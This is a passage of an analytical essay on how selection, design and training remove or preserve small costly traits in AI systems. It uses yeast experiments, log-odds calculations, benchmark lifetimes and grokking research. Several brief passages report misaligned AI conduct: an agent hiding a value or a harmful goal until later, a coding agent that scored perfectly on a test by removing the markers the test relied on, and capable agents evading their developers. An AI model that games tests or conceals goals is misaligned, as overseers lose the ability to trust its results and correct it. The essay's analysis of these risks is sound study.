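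Song and colleagues propose that environments change before most beneficial mutations can finish spreading. They simulated populations in which the environment changed every 2 to 200 generations. Some mutations never had any effect, and others switched between helpful and harmful as the environment changed. Few of the temporarily helpful mutations took over. In the long run, most of the mutations that did take over had no effect, even though selection was constantly strong. The pattern held in populations with an effective size as small as 500, and in simulations where harsh environments reduced the population.

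The sizes of the benefits are laboratory measurements, but the success rates in nature are calculations, and the explanation of the natural record rests on simulations. Those simulations depend on the assumption that temporarily beneficial mutations are harmful when averaged over many generations. In a supplement, Song and colleagues report that only a negative average effect, rather than one close to zero or positive, produced results broadly consistent with natural genomes. The simulations therefore show what follows when helpful periods are too short and a trait is harmful overall, but they give no independent evidence that most real traits have that history.

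### What did the reviewers object to?

The published review file contains several challenges to the measurements and conclusions. One reviewer pointed out that the main dataset could exaggerate the share of beneficial mutations because it left out essential genes, in which many mutations would be lethal. Song and colleagues answered that fewer than 20% of genes in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli* are essential. Even if no protein change in those genes ever spread, the estimated ratio would fall by less than a fifth.

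The same reviewer worried that most of the measured benefits were below 1%, close to the method's detection limit, so a slightly stricter threshold might reclassify many of the mutations as having no effect. Song and colleagues reran the analysis with three thresholds for statistical significance and got consistent results. They had also tried a beneficial mutation rate one-tenth of the observed value. These checks help because the original ratio was so large, but the estimates of individual small effects remain imprecise. Another reviewer doubted that estimates from artificial laboratory environments apply in nature, and changing the statistical threshold can't resolve that doubt.

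Another problem is that Song and colleagues sequenced only one yeast clone from each population, so some of the mutations they called substitutions may have been rare in the population. They replied that this probably makes their result conservative. Beneficial mutations are more likely to be still spreading or already declining in a changing environment, so counting them as substitutions would inflate the figures for changing environments more than those for constant ones. Chen and Zhang had sequenced whole populations in the smaller experiment and found a similar pattern.

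A reviewer also objected that the yeast experiment showed only that fewer beneficial mutations succeeded, not that such mutations became neutral or harmful when conditions changed. Song and colleagues accepted the point and rewrote their conclusion to say that frequent environmental changes prevent beneficial mutations from fixing (spreading to the whole population).

Olivier Tenaillon, who reviewed the paper, argued that the simulated environments changed at intervals close to 1/s generations, which is in the intermediate regime, and that faster or slower change would give different results. Song and colleagues denied choosing the intervals to fall in that regime and pointed to the range of 2 to 200 generations. They added a discussion of timescales and acknowledge that very brief changes may leave no time for a response.

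Other yeast data show how much the boundaries between fast, intermediate and slow change can vary. In *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change*, about 20% of a yeast population had adapted to the antifungal drug fluconazole after 48 generations. In a medium containing glycerol and ethanol, about 15% had adapted after 144 generations. An epoch of 100 generations would be fairly long for adapting to the drug but short for adapting to the glycerol and ethanol medium.

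The three reviewers of the revised paper had no major objections left. The commentary *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025) concluded that the simulations and yeast experiments reconcile the many beneficial mutations seen in laboratories with the apparently neutral long-term record.

### A cost in every environment

These experiments are closest to the case of a refund agent whose wildlife check helps during enforcement and hurts during neglect. Strain C's advantage became a disadvantage at high salinity, and most of the yeast mutations that failed to spread in changing environments had effects that could reverse. The experiments provide much less evidence about a check that uses 1% of the computing budget and lowers sales by 1% under every regulator.

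The nearest comparison is Chen and Zhang's second rotation, in which mutations tended to stay helpful or harmful as conditions changed. Chen and Zhang found no signal of blocked adaptation there. This is some evidence that change alone doesn't protect a trait from selection, although the experiment tracked beneficial mutations rather than a small permanent cost.

Noise could still delay the removal of such a cost. If Rescan and colleagues are right that swings in population size increased drift, those swings would also affect a variant with a constant 1% cost. This cost would be hard to see in experiments of this length. At 1% per generation, a costly variant that started at 99% of the population would fall only to about 97% over the 100 generations of the algae experiment, and to about 3% over the 800 generations of Song and colleagues' yeast experiment. It would fall below 1% over Chen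 and Zhang's 1,120 generations, but they did not track a variant of that kind.

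## Which changes in AI reset a cost, and which leave it in place?

The algae and yeast faced changes in salinity or growth medium. For AI systems, conditions change when customers give them new tasks, researchers find better training methods, or companies rebuild old products on new models. Such a change may leave a trait's cost unchanged, turn it into a benefit, shrink it, or put the trait back into systems that had lost it. The log-odds behave differently in each case. The figures for these four cases are illustrative calculations from the log-odds rule, not published findings.

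### A cost on every task

Shops might switch their agents from handling refunds to booking deliveries, and later to answering complaints. If the wildlife check uses 1% of the computing budget on every kind of task, the lean variant keeps its 1% advantage through both changes. After 300 rounds of refunds, 300 of deliveries and 314 of complaints, the check's share has fallen from 99% to 1%, just as it would have after 914 rounds of refunds.

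Selection can also remove the check when the size of its cost varies. If the cost is 0.5% for refunds, 1% for deliveries and 1.5% for complaints, and each task lasts equally long, removal still takes about 914 rounds. The check's share would rise again only if the cost became a benefit.

A higher price is a disadvantage of this kind, because buyers can compare prices on any task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task on a general index and about 60% of the cost on an index of coding agents.

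These gaps are far larger than a 1% overhead. If Astra carried such an overhead, removing it would lower its cost on the general index from 40% of Fable's to 39.6%, which would hardly affect a buyer's choice between the two. The overhead would matter mainly in a choice between otherwise similar versions of Astra.

A change of task can still affect the check indirectly, through bundling. If the best delivery agent happens to run the check, the check spreads with it when shops switch to deliveries. The check's log-odds jump once, then fall by 0.01 a round as before.

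### A cost that becomes a benefit

Suppose some agents ask the customer for confirmation before every step they can't undo. The questions waste time on short tasks, which puts these agents at a 2% disadvantage per round, but give them a 1% advantage on long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin hours of work.

If a fraction p of rounds are short tasks, the average cost in percent is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. It is 1% when two thirds of the rounds are short tasks and zero when one third are. If companies gave their agents longer tasks, the cost could therefore disappear without any change to the agents.

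At an average cost of 1% per round, agents that ask for confirmation fall from 99% of the market to 1% in about 919 rounds. That estimate is reliable only if the average cost outweighs luck in the order of tasks. By the averaging test, this happens after about 24 rounds if short and long tasks alternate at random in epochs of 12 rounds, long before the agents' share reaches 1%.

A past average can mislead if the mix of tasks is shifting steadily in one direction. Suppose short tasks decline at a constant rate from all of the work to none over 300 rounds. Asking for confirmation is a 2% disadvantage at the start, makes no difference by round 200 and is a 1% advantage by round 300. Agents that ask would fall from half of the market to 12% by round 200, then recover to 18% by round 300. Someone who measured the disadvantage in the first few rounds would have predicted a share of 0.2% by round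 300.

### A cost that shrinks

Cheaper computing doesn't by itself reduce a relative cost. If the price of computing halves, a check that takes 1% of the budget still takes 1%. That share shrinks when the rest of the work grows while the check stays the same size, or when engineers improve the check's efficiency faster than that of everything else.

For example, an agent might process 10,000 words per case while a check reads 200, a cost of 2%. A year later, the agent handles more complicated cases and processes 20,000 words for each. If the check still reads 200 words per case, its cost has fallen to 1%.

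Let the cost start at s and shrink at a constant rate g, so that after t years it is s × e^(−gt). With n rounds a year, the log-odds then fall at a yearly rate of ns × e^(−gt). Adding this up over all future years gives a finite total:

total fall in log-odds = ns / g

For a cost that halves every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With a starting cost of 2% and eight rounds a year, the total fall is 8 × 0.02 / 0.69, or about 0.23. However long competition continues, the costly variant's market share falls only from 50% to 44%, or from 99% to 98.7%.

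More frequent rounds can change that result. With one round a day, the total fall is about 10.5, enough to take the costly variant from 99% to 1%. This takes about three years, compared with 15 months if the cost had stayed at 2%. But if the cost started below about 1.7%, even daily rounds would never bring the variant down to 1%.

The total fall is finite here because the cost shrinks by a constant fraction each year. If engineers could never get the check below 0.1% of the budget, selection would eventually remove it, but only as slowly as it removes a constant 0.1% cost. A cost might also shrink ever more slowly, to half its starting size after one year, a third after two and a quarter after three. The total fall then has no limit, but with eight rounds a year and a starting cost of 2%, going from 50% to 1% would take about three trillion years.

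### Values that an agent can postpone

An agent can also make a cost small by postponing most of it. Carl Shulman's *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) makes this argument with two imaginary civilisations that send self-copying probes into space. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

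The Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts, who use no resources on anyone's welfare, by waiting until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range before they use resources on happy lives. Until then, their only disadvantage is having to carry the instructions.

Shulman suggests that this cost could be tiny. A probe would need vast amounts of navigational and technical information, so a few more directives might add one part in a billion to its data. Since the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, the directives might slow it by only about one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.

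The argument also depends on the race ending. Shulman accepts that any penalty would be too much if unclaimed resources extended without limit, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of space puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light years out of reach.

The log-odds rule leads to the same conclusion. A probe that copied itself every ten light years would go through a billion rounds over 10 billion light years. If a trait had a cost of one in a trillion, those rounds would lower its log-odds by 0.001, taking its share from 50% to 49.98%. Removing the cost would take about nine trillion rounds.

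The economist Robin Hanson, who had written about such races, agreed in the comments on the post, provided that the patient civilisation controls a large part of the frontier at the start and competes as aggressively as everyone else until a star system has fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter doubted that the competition would end, since a civilisation might have to spend all its resources defending what it had captured.

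A refund agent could similarly postpone its concern for wildlife, skipping the check for now and carrying one line of instructions to start protecting wildlife later. If that line lowered the agent's copying rate by 0.01%, selection would need about 92,000 rounds to reduce its market share from 99% to 1%. The same reasoning applies to harmful goals, such as the bookkeeping machine's plan to make paperclips once it has the money.

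Postponing a value protects it less well on Earth than in Shulman's example, because competition in a market doesn't end the way it does once the last galaxy is settled. When the agent starts running the check, it bears the full 1% cost, and shops can still replace it. Some values can't be postponed at all. For example, a check meant to prevent harm from today's refunds does nothing if the agent runs it in ten years. Distillation can also easily lose a value that has no effect on present behaviour.

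### A cost that returns when developers rebuild

Shulman expected machines to preserve their values much better than animals preserve their genes. When computers copy a file, they can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes lasting changes many orders of magnitude rarer. But developers also rebuild systems, and a rebuild can restore a trait that selection had removed if the new system learns it again from the standard training documents.

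Let p be the costly variant's share and u the fraction of lean lineages that regain the trait in each round. Selection lowers the share by about s × p × (1 − p) per round, and rebuilding raises it by u × (1 − p). The two cancel when sp = u, so the share settles at

p = u / s

When selection removes a check and some lineages keep regaining it, the two processes can reach what biologists call a mutation–selection balance. If the check has a 2% cost and 0.5% of the lineages without it regain it each round, it settles at 25% of the market. If the rate of regaining the check exceeds its cost, the check persists everywhere.

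The balance takes a long time to reach. In the 25% example, a check that starts at 99% needs about 460 rounds to fall to 30%, which is nearly 60 years at eight rounds a year.

Companies usually rebuild their agents at intervals rather than a little in every round. Suppose every company rebuilds every K rounds, and each rebuild restores the check in a fraction r of the lean agents, those that lack it. Between rebuilds, a small group of lean agents grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s)^K relative to the agents with the check. The rebuild then leaves a fraction 1 − r of them lean, so lean agents can't spread if r is greater than 1 − (1 − s)^K.

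At a cost of 1% and with 12 rounds between rebuilds, that threshold is 11.4%, so training documents that restored the check in one rebuild out of eight (12.5%) would keep it in nearly every agent. With 548 rounds between rebuilds, the threshold is 99.6%, and documents that restored it in 99 rebuilds out of 100 would not be enough.

Rebuilding can also remove the check from agents that have it. Suppose that each round, 2% of lean agents gain the check and 1% of agents with the check lose it. If the check cost nothing, agents with it would settle at 67% of the market. A 1% cost lowers that only to 59%.

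### How long do conditions in AI last?

No one has measured how long a small overhead remains a disadvantage in AI development. But developers choose their aims partly by benchmarks, so the useful life of a benchmark gives a rough idea of how fast those aims change.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it appeared on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The test changed slightly between those dates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

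OpenAI supported SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, for about 18 months. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced its release on 13 August 2024, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced the end of that support on 23 February 2026. OpenAI ended its support mainly because of flaws in the benchmark, rather than because models were reaching perfect scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions, and every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the problems or their solutions from its training data. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

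*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a similar finding from the *International AI Safety Report* that models' accuracy on PhD-level science questions rose from near random (33%) to expert level (70%) within 15 months.

The well-known benchmarks that models mastered quickly aren't a fair sample of all benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that 29 were highly saturated, including 42.9% of those released within the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference between the two age groups was not statistically significant. More than half of the recent benchmarks and nearly half of the oldest could therefore still separate the best models, which puts an epoch of 18 months towards the short end.

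Training methods have changed less often than benchmarks, though the evidence is thinner. FrontierMath's original three tiers appeared in November 2024, when leading models scored below 2%. 量子位 attributes the need for a fourth tier to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, led Epoch AI's capabilities index in December 2024. If no later change in training counts as the start of a new period, the period of reasoning models had lasted 21 months by September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which suggests that the broad stages of training have stayed the same, though there could have been large changes within each stage.

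Architectures seem to last longer still. The transformer, the neural-network design behind the GPT series, dates from 2017.

A new training method can change one overhead but not another. Suppose reasoning makes a refund agent write ten times as much before it acts. The overhead of its wildlife check drops from 1% to about 0.1% if the agent runs the check once per refund, but stays at 1% if the agent runs it at every step of its reasoning. An engineer would need to know how the check works, as well as when the new method arrived, to tell whether the old figure still applies.

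### Why doesn't saturation reverse selection?

A saturated benchmark no longer separates the best models. To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, an estimate of how large the gap could be by chance. If the result is R, their saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and close to 0 when it is much larger.

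By this measure, a benchmark can remain useful after AI systems have solved every problem in it. On the corrected Tier 4, 量子位 reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for Astra. The formula gives an index of about 0.43 for these three scores, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as moderate, though they normally use five models. Epoch AI called the tier saturated because some model had solved each problem on at least one attempt, even though the leading models' scores still differed.

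Even complete saturation only stops people from using the test to choose between variants. Suppose a company chooses its agents only by benchmark score, and then all agents start scoring the same. The lean agents' 1% advantage no longer affects the choice, so s is zero and the shares stay where they are rather than returning to where they started. If this happened in a quarter of all rounds, removing a 1% cost would take about 1,220 rounds instead of 914.

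Selection may continue even after a benchmark saturates. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter, which would keep out agents that score well below the leaders. When scores are equal, buyers have more reason to compare prices, as they could with Astra and Fable 5.1. A 1% overhead raises the price of each task, so saturation could strengthen selection against the overhead.

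Developers also tend to replace an old test with a harder one for the same skill. After OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, another test of software engineering. Epoch AI followed Tier 4 with a test of 68 open problems in mathematics, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each model has a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other models solved none.

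An agent with a 1% overhead would lose $3 of that budget on every problem. It would have had the same relative disadvantage on the older test if computing was limited there too. The change of benchmark ended an epoch for people who measure AI progress, but not for this overhead.

A method that raises scores can also make an old test separate models again. Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when the best models score alike but may still be far from the highest possible score. They note that a shift such as the arrival of reasoning models or models that use software tools can then spread the scores out again. Selection through that test would resume, and there is no reason to think the overhead would have become an advantage in the meantime.

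Retiring a benchmark does matter for traits that its flaws had put at a disadvantage. For example, some developers might carefully remove published test problems from their training data. This would have put their models at a disadvantage on SWE-bench Verified, since OpenAI found that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of such exposure on SWE-bench Pro, so switching to that test should reduce the disadvantage.

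### How many rounds fit into one epoch?

Suppose an epoch lasts 18 months and its end can turn a cost into a benefit. The effect of selection within one epoch depends on how many rounds fit into it. New models take the lead in Epoch AI's index between seven and eight times a year, which gives about 12 rounds. Daily comparisons of prompts give 548 rounds. The table shows what happens to a variant with a 1% cost in that time, and the smallest cost that would let selection cut a variant's market share from 99% to 1%.

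| Rounds a year | Rounds in 18 months | Share left, starting from 50% | Share left, starting from 99% | Smallest cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 47% | 98.9% | 54% |
| 48 | 72 | 33% | 98% | 12% |
| 365 | 548 | 0.4% | 29% | 1.7% |
| 8,760 | 13,140 | practically none | practically none | 0.07% |

At eight rounds a year, the 914 rounds needed to remove a 1% cost would take about 114 years and span about 76 epochs. Each epoch changes the check's share only slightly, so whether selection removes the check depends on its average cost over the whole period. Forecasting the outcome would require predicting the laws, tasks and training methods of all those years.

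With daily rounds, the same reduction takes less than two epochs. If half of a company's agents had a 1% overhead, comparing prompts every day could reduce that share to 0.4% before conditions changed. If 99% of them had it at the start, 29% would still have it at the end of the epoch, and it could spread again if a new law made it useful. A company can't vary a frontier model's parameters every day, so the row with eight rounds a year is a better approximation for a concern in those parameters.

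These results depend less on the 18-month figure than on the number of rounds per year. With 14-month epochs, the share of the variant with a 1% cost would fall from 50% to 48% at eight rounds a year and to 1.4% with daily rounds. Even a nine-year epoch, roughly the age of the transformer, contains only 72 rounds at eight a year, which would leave the variant with 33%.

### What if research speeds up?

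Hendrycks's argument depends on AI systems going through generations ever faster, but faster research also brings new architectures, training methods and tasks sooner. If research runs four times as fast, companies might release 32 leading models a year instead of eight, while an epoch shrinks from 18 months to four and a half, so each epoch would still have 12 rounds.

The 914 rounds take 29 years instead of 114, so selection removes a cost that applies on every task four times as fast in calendar time. But a cost that changes sign must still be a disadvantage on average over 76 epochs before selection removes it.

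If selection rounds and the shrinking of a trait's cost speed up by the same factor, the trait's final share doesn't change. For example, if the number of rounds per year and the rate of shrinkage both quadruple, the total fall, ns/g, stays the same, and the 2% cost in the earlier example still reduces the trait's share from 50% to 44%, only sooner. The same is true of a trait that rebuilding restores. If companies rebuild four times as often and also hold four times as many rounds, the fraction u that regains the trait in each round is unchanged, and so is u/s.

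Rounds per epoch rise only if selection speeds up more than change in the conditions does. This could happen if software compared prompts every hour while laws and customers' needs continued to change at a human pace. Rounds per epoch could also fall if research ran ten times as fast but shops still chose their agents once a year, when their contracts ended. An epoch would then last about eight weeks, and most epochs would pass without a single round.

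Benchmark lifetimes can't show which of these is more likely, because research progress is what makes most benchmarks obsolete. Research progress affects laws and contracts much less. Hendrycks's highest counts come from a scenario in which AI systems develop further AI systems. That would speed up both the rounds and the discovery of new designs, so a million generations could contain a great many epochs, and the number of generations alone doesn't show how many.

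## Does deliberate design make the number of rounds unimportant?

The 1/s rule describes how selection changes the shares of variants that already exist. A developer who knows where an overhead is doesn't have to wait for those shares to change. If the wildlife check is a line in the refund agent's instructions, an engineer can delete the line and update all the company's agents the same night, whereas selection would take 914 rounds to remove a 1% overhead.

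The same control lets a company keep the check. If it updates all its agents together, it offers customers no version without the check, so selection within the company stops. Selection between companies still acts on the 1%, and the check stays until the company drops it or loses its business to a rival that doesn't use it.

Engineers can also reduce the check's cost, which slows its removal. At a cost of 1%, the share of systems with the check falls from 99% to 50% in 457 rounds. If a revision then cuts the cost to 0.1%, the fall from 50% to 1% takes another 4,593 rounds instead of another 457.

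Whether a company removes an overhead depends on whether the saving exceeds the cost of the repair. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing saves $100,000 a year by removing a 1% overhead, which easily pays for a week of an engineer's time. Removing an overhead of one part in a hundred thousand saves it only $100 a year, so nobody looks for it. At a company that spends $10 billion a year, removing the same tiny overhead saves $100,000. The smallest overhead that deliberate design removes therefore depends on the budget and the difficulty of the repair, whereas under selection it depends on the number of rounds.

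A concern for wildlife is hardest to remove when it is in a model's parameters, because the developer may have to train and compare several versions of the model.

### Selection, learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adjust after its conditions change. Each individual in their model chooses between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, the same one for everybody, and individuals who chose the other leave no copies. A lineage that always makes the same choice eventually dies out, so the lineage that grows fastest divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds.

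Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by using any other division its *growth regret*. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, then

growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For small errors, growth regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error, as it was for the traders who misjudged a coin. The *adaptation time* is the number of generations a population needs to reduce its growth regret to a chosen fraction of the starting value, such as 1%.

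In the numerical example, p changes permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest behave in the old way. The three mechanisms differ in what can happen to the badly adapted majority:

- Under *Darwinian* evolution, the majority never changes its behaviour, and the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage displaces it.
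- Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the majority also learns. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and the next generation inherits the improvement.
- Under *agent-directed* evolution, the majority first produces one or more variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

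Lo and Zhao simulated each mechanism 200,000 times and obtained these average adaptation times, in generations:

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The log-odds rule explains the Darwinian column. The well-adapted lineage gains an average of 0.081 in log-odds per generation, so the old behaviour has a relative cost of about 8%. The lineage starts at log-odds of −9.2, and regret falls to 1% of its initial value when the lineage reaches log-odds of 2.2, or about 90% of the population. A rise of 11.4 at 0.081 per generation takes 141 generations. The simulated figure is slightly higher because the log-odds move up or down in jumps of 0.41, and the last jump usually overshoots.

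Most of that time passes while the well-adapted lineage is still rare, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. This delay grows without limit as the lineage's initial share shrinks. Because the model has no mutation, selection can't produce the right behaviour if nobody has it at the start. Learning has no such delay, because the majority improves itself.

Learning has a greater advantage over selection when costs are small. If the old behaviour cost 1% instead of 8%, selection would need about 1,140 generations for the same improvement. Learning would still need about 22, because it closes 10% of the gap per generation regardless of the cost.

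In the long run, though, learning beats selection only if the fraction of the gap it closes per generation exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), where Δ is the well-adapted lineage's advantage in log-odds. The threshold is 7.8% in the example and about 1% for a 1% cost. When Lo and Zhao slowed learning to 1% of the gap per generation, the adaptation time rose to 223 generations, longer than the 145 that selection takes with no learning. Slow learning delays adaptation because it improves the majority a little each generation, which reduces the advantage that would have let the well-adapted lineage replace the majority. A developer who trims a check's cost a little at a time could protect the check from selection in the same way.

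### What does a search need to know?

Extra variants bring diminishing returns. In the example, adaptation takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. An agent that wants only speed would still produce as many variants as it could, but one that also counts the resources used would stop sooner. When each variant takes 5% of the resources of a generation of learning, total resource use in the example is lowest with five variants, or with none if a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap. An overhead that is hard to find may therefore survive because the search isn't worth the resources it would take.

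The model also assumes the evaluator knows which variant is best, but in practice small differences take many trials to detect. If the cost of handling a refund has a standard deviation as large as its average, two refund agents whose average costs differ by 1% must each handle about 80,000 requests before the difference is twice its standard error. For a 0.1% difference, the number is 8 million. The amount of testing needed grows as 1/s², while the number of rounds selection needs grows only as 1/s. Design can replace hundreds of rounds with one well-measured comparison, but for tiny costs that comparison requires a very large number of requests, unless the engineer can find the costs by reading the code or counting operations.

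A search can also head in the wrong direction. Lo and Zhao consider an evaluator that rewards variants for approaching the wrong behaviour. Progress by the evaluator's measure is then exactly as fast as before, and producing more variants only takes the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

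Selection can eventually correct such an error, because it acts on how the lineages actually grow, but correcting a small error takes many generations. If the evaluator's target in the example were 55% instead of 60%, the searching lineage would come close to 55% within about six generations. It would then have a disadvantage of only about 0.5% per generation against a lineage at 60%. If the lineage at 60% started at one in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to become as common as the searching lineage.

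The evaluator may score the refund agents on the wrong target. If a company scores them only on refunds per dollar, it will remove the wildlife check even if the fines later exceed the savings. If it scores them on a wildlife test instead, it may keep a check that does well on the test but protects no animals.

### Training as a separate source of small costs

Before a model competes with any other, its developer adjusts its parameters over many training steps. These steps aren't rounds of selection, because the developer is changing one network rather than copying some networks and dropping others. But training can apply a small penalty to part of a network at every step, and researchers have measured how long such a penalty takes to have an effect.

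The cost is *weight decay*, which shrinks all of a network's parameters at each step by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. A part that needs large parameters loses more to decay than one that performs the same function with small parameters, and training has to keep restoring what it loses.

The effect is easiest to see in *grokking*. A network learning a simple rule, such as addition on a clock face, may first memorise its training examples, answering those correctly but failing on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it starts to answer new examples correctly too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to two kinds of circuit, meaning groups of parameters that perform a computation together. Memorising circuits form quickly. Generalising circuits form slowly but are more efficient, meaning they produce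 the same outputs with smaller parameters, so they eventually replace the memorising ones.

Earlier work found that weaker weight decay makes the delay longer. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Liu and colleagues observed this in experiments, and Lyu and colleagues proved it in 2023.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) expresses the relation in a form much like the purge rule. The delay is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the parameter sizes of the memorising and generalising solutions, divided by the rate at which decay shrinks the parameters. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, decay alone would halve the parameters in 693 steps, and at a tenth of that strength it would take 6,931. In 293 training runs on three small tasks, an inverse relation accounted for 97% of the variation in delay with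 decay strength and 92% of the variation with learning rate.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a weaker relation. In its fit to 297 runs, the delay is proportional to the decay strength to the power −0.64, so making the decay ten times weaker would multiply the delay by 4.4 rather than 10. The fit accounts for about 73% of the variation, and the share of the data used for training has a steeper effect than decay does. In both studies the delay is longer when decay is weaker, but the exact 1/s form may hold only in some set-ups.

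An inverse relation by itself also does not show that one circuit has displaced another. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same scaling in models whose internal features never change, including simple linear ones.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested the cause more directly by controlling the overall size of a network's parameters, called the weight norm. Without this control, networks began to generalise when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value, within 1–2% across a twofold range of training data. Holding the norm above that value delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it, and runs that ended without generalising had stopped too early.

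Pressures other than weight decay can also produce grokking. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that generalised late without any weight decay, while their parameters grew. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm* replaced weight decay with other penalties and found that weaker penalties again meant longer delays. Under one of these penalties, the usual measure of parameter size rose even as the network generalised. What training removes therefore depends on the penalty the developer chooses.

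These results come from small networks that learn arithmetic and similar puzzles, so they don't show how fast training would remove a value from a language model. The simplest case would be a value stored in parameters that do nothing else and never affect the training score. If weight decay shrank those parameters by one part in 100,000 per step, they would still be at 99% of their original size after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, and would take about 460,000 steps to reach 1%. But parameters usually serve several purposes, and training would maintain those that other tasks need.

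### Who controls copying?

Designers can control an overhead only if people decide which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI with domesticated animals depends on the same condition. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard they count the house cat as only partly domesticated, since most cats choose their own mates. They regard AI systems as fully domesticated so far, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself.

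In their view, engineers exercise design both by guiding which variants arise and by choosing which to keep. The choice matters more because it determines the outcome even when the variants are random. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, however. An army could breed them for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction.

Hendrycks objects that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. They cite the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed security failures at the airline Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

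A rare disaster can outweigh a small steady saving. If airlines that skimp on security grow 1% faster each year than careful ones but each have a 2% yearly chance of bankruptcy, a large group of them shrinks by about 1% a year relative to the careful ones (1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99). The comparison works only if the failures are visible and buyers can trace them to their source. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors because it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well.

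Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that this kind of breeding can last. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them. One is that nobody controls AI centrally. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and companies, users, platforms and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that every lineage will converge on one type.

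Boudry's answer about small costs is persuasive but limited. If some shops pay extra for refund agents with the wildlife check and others buy the cheapest agent, each group can keep its own variant indefinitely. But with many breeders, no single one can keep a trait everywhere. A developer who pays for the check protects it only in its own systems, and anyone who downloads the model can try to train the check out.

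Another objection is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which makes deception and escape more likely, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers selected cows for milk and dogs for fur, traits that didn't affect the farmers' control over them. Boudry points out that chess programs became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone needn't weaken control, but an agent that can write software and rent a server has more ways to get around its developer than a chess program, which can do neither.

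### Tests that miss rare failures

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the point Müller and colleagues made in July 2026 about judging AI systems by their outward behaviour. But he says the same was true of all breeding until recently, since dog breeders knew nothing about genes.

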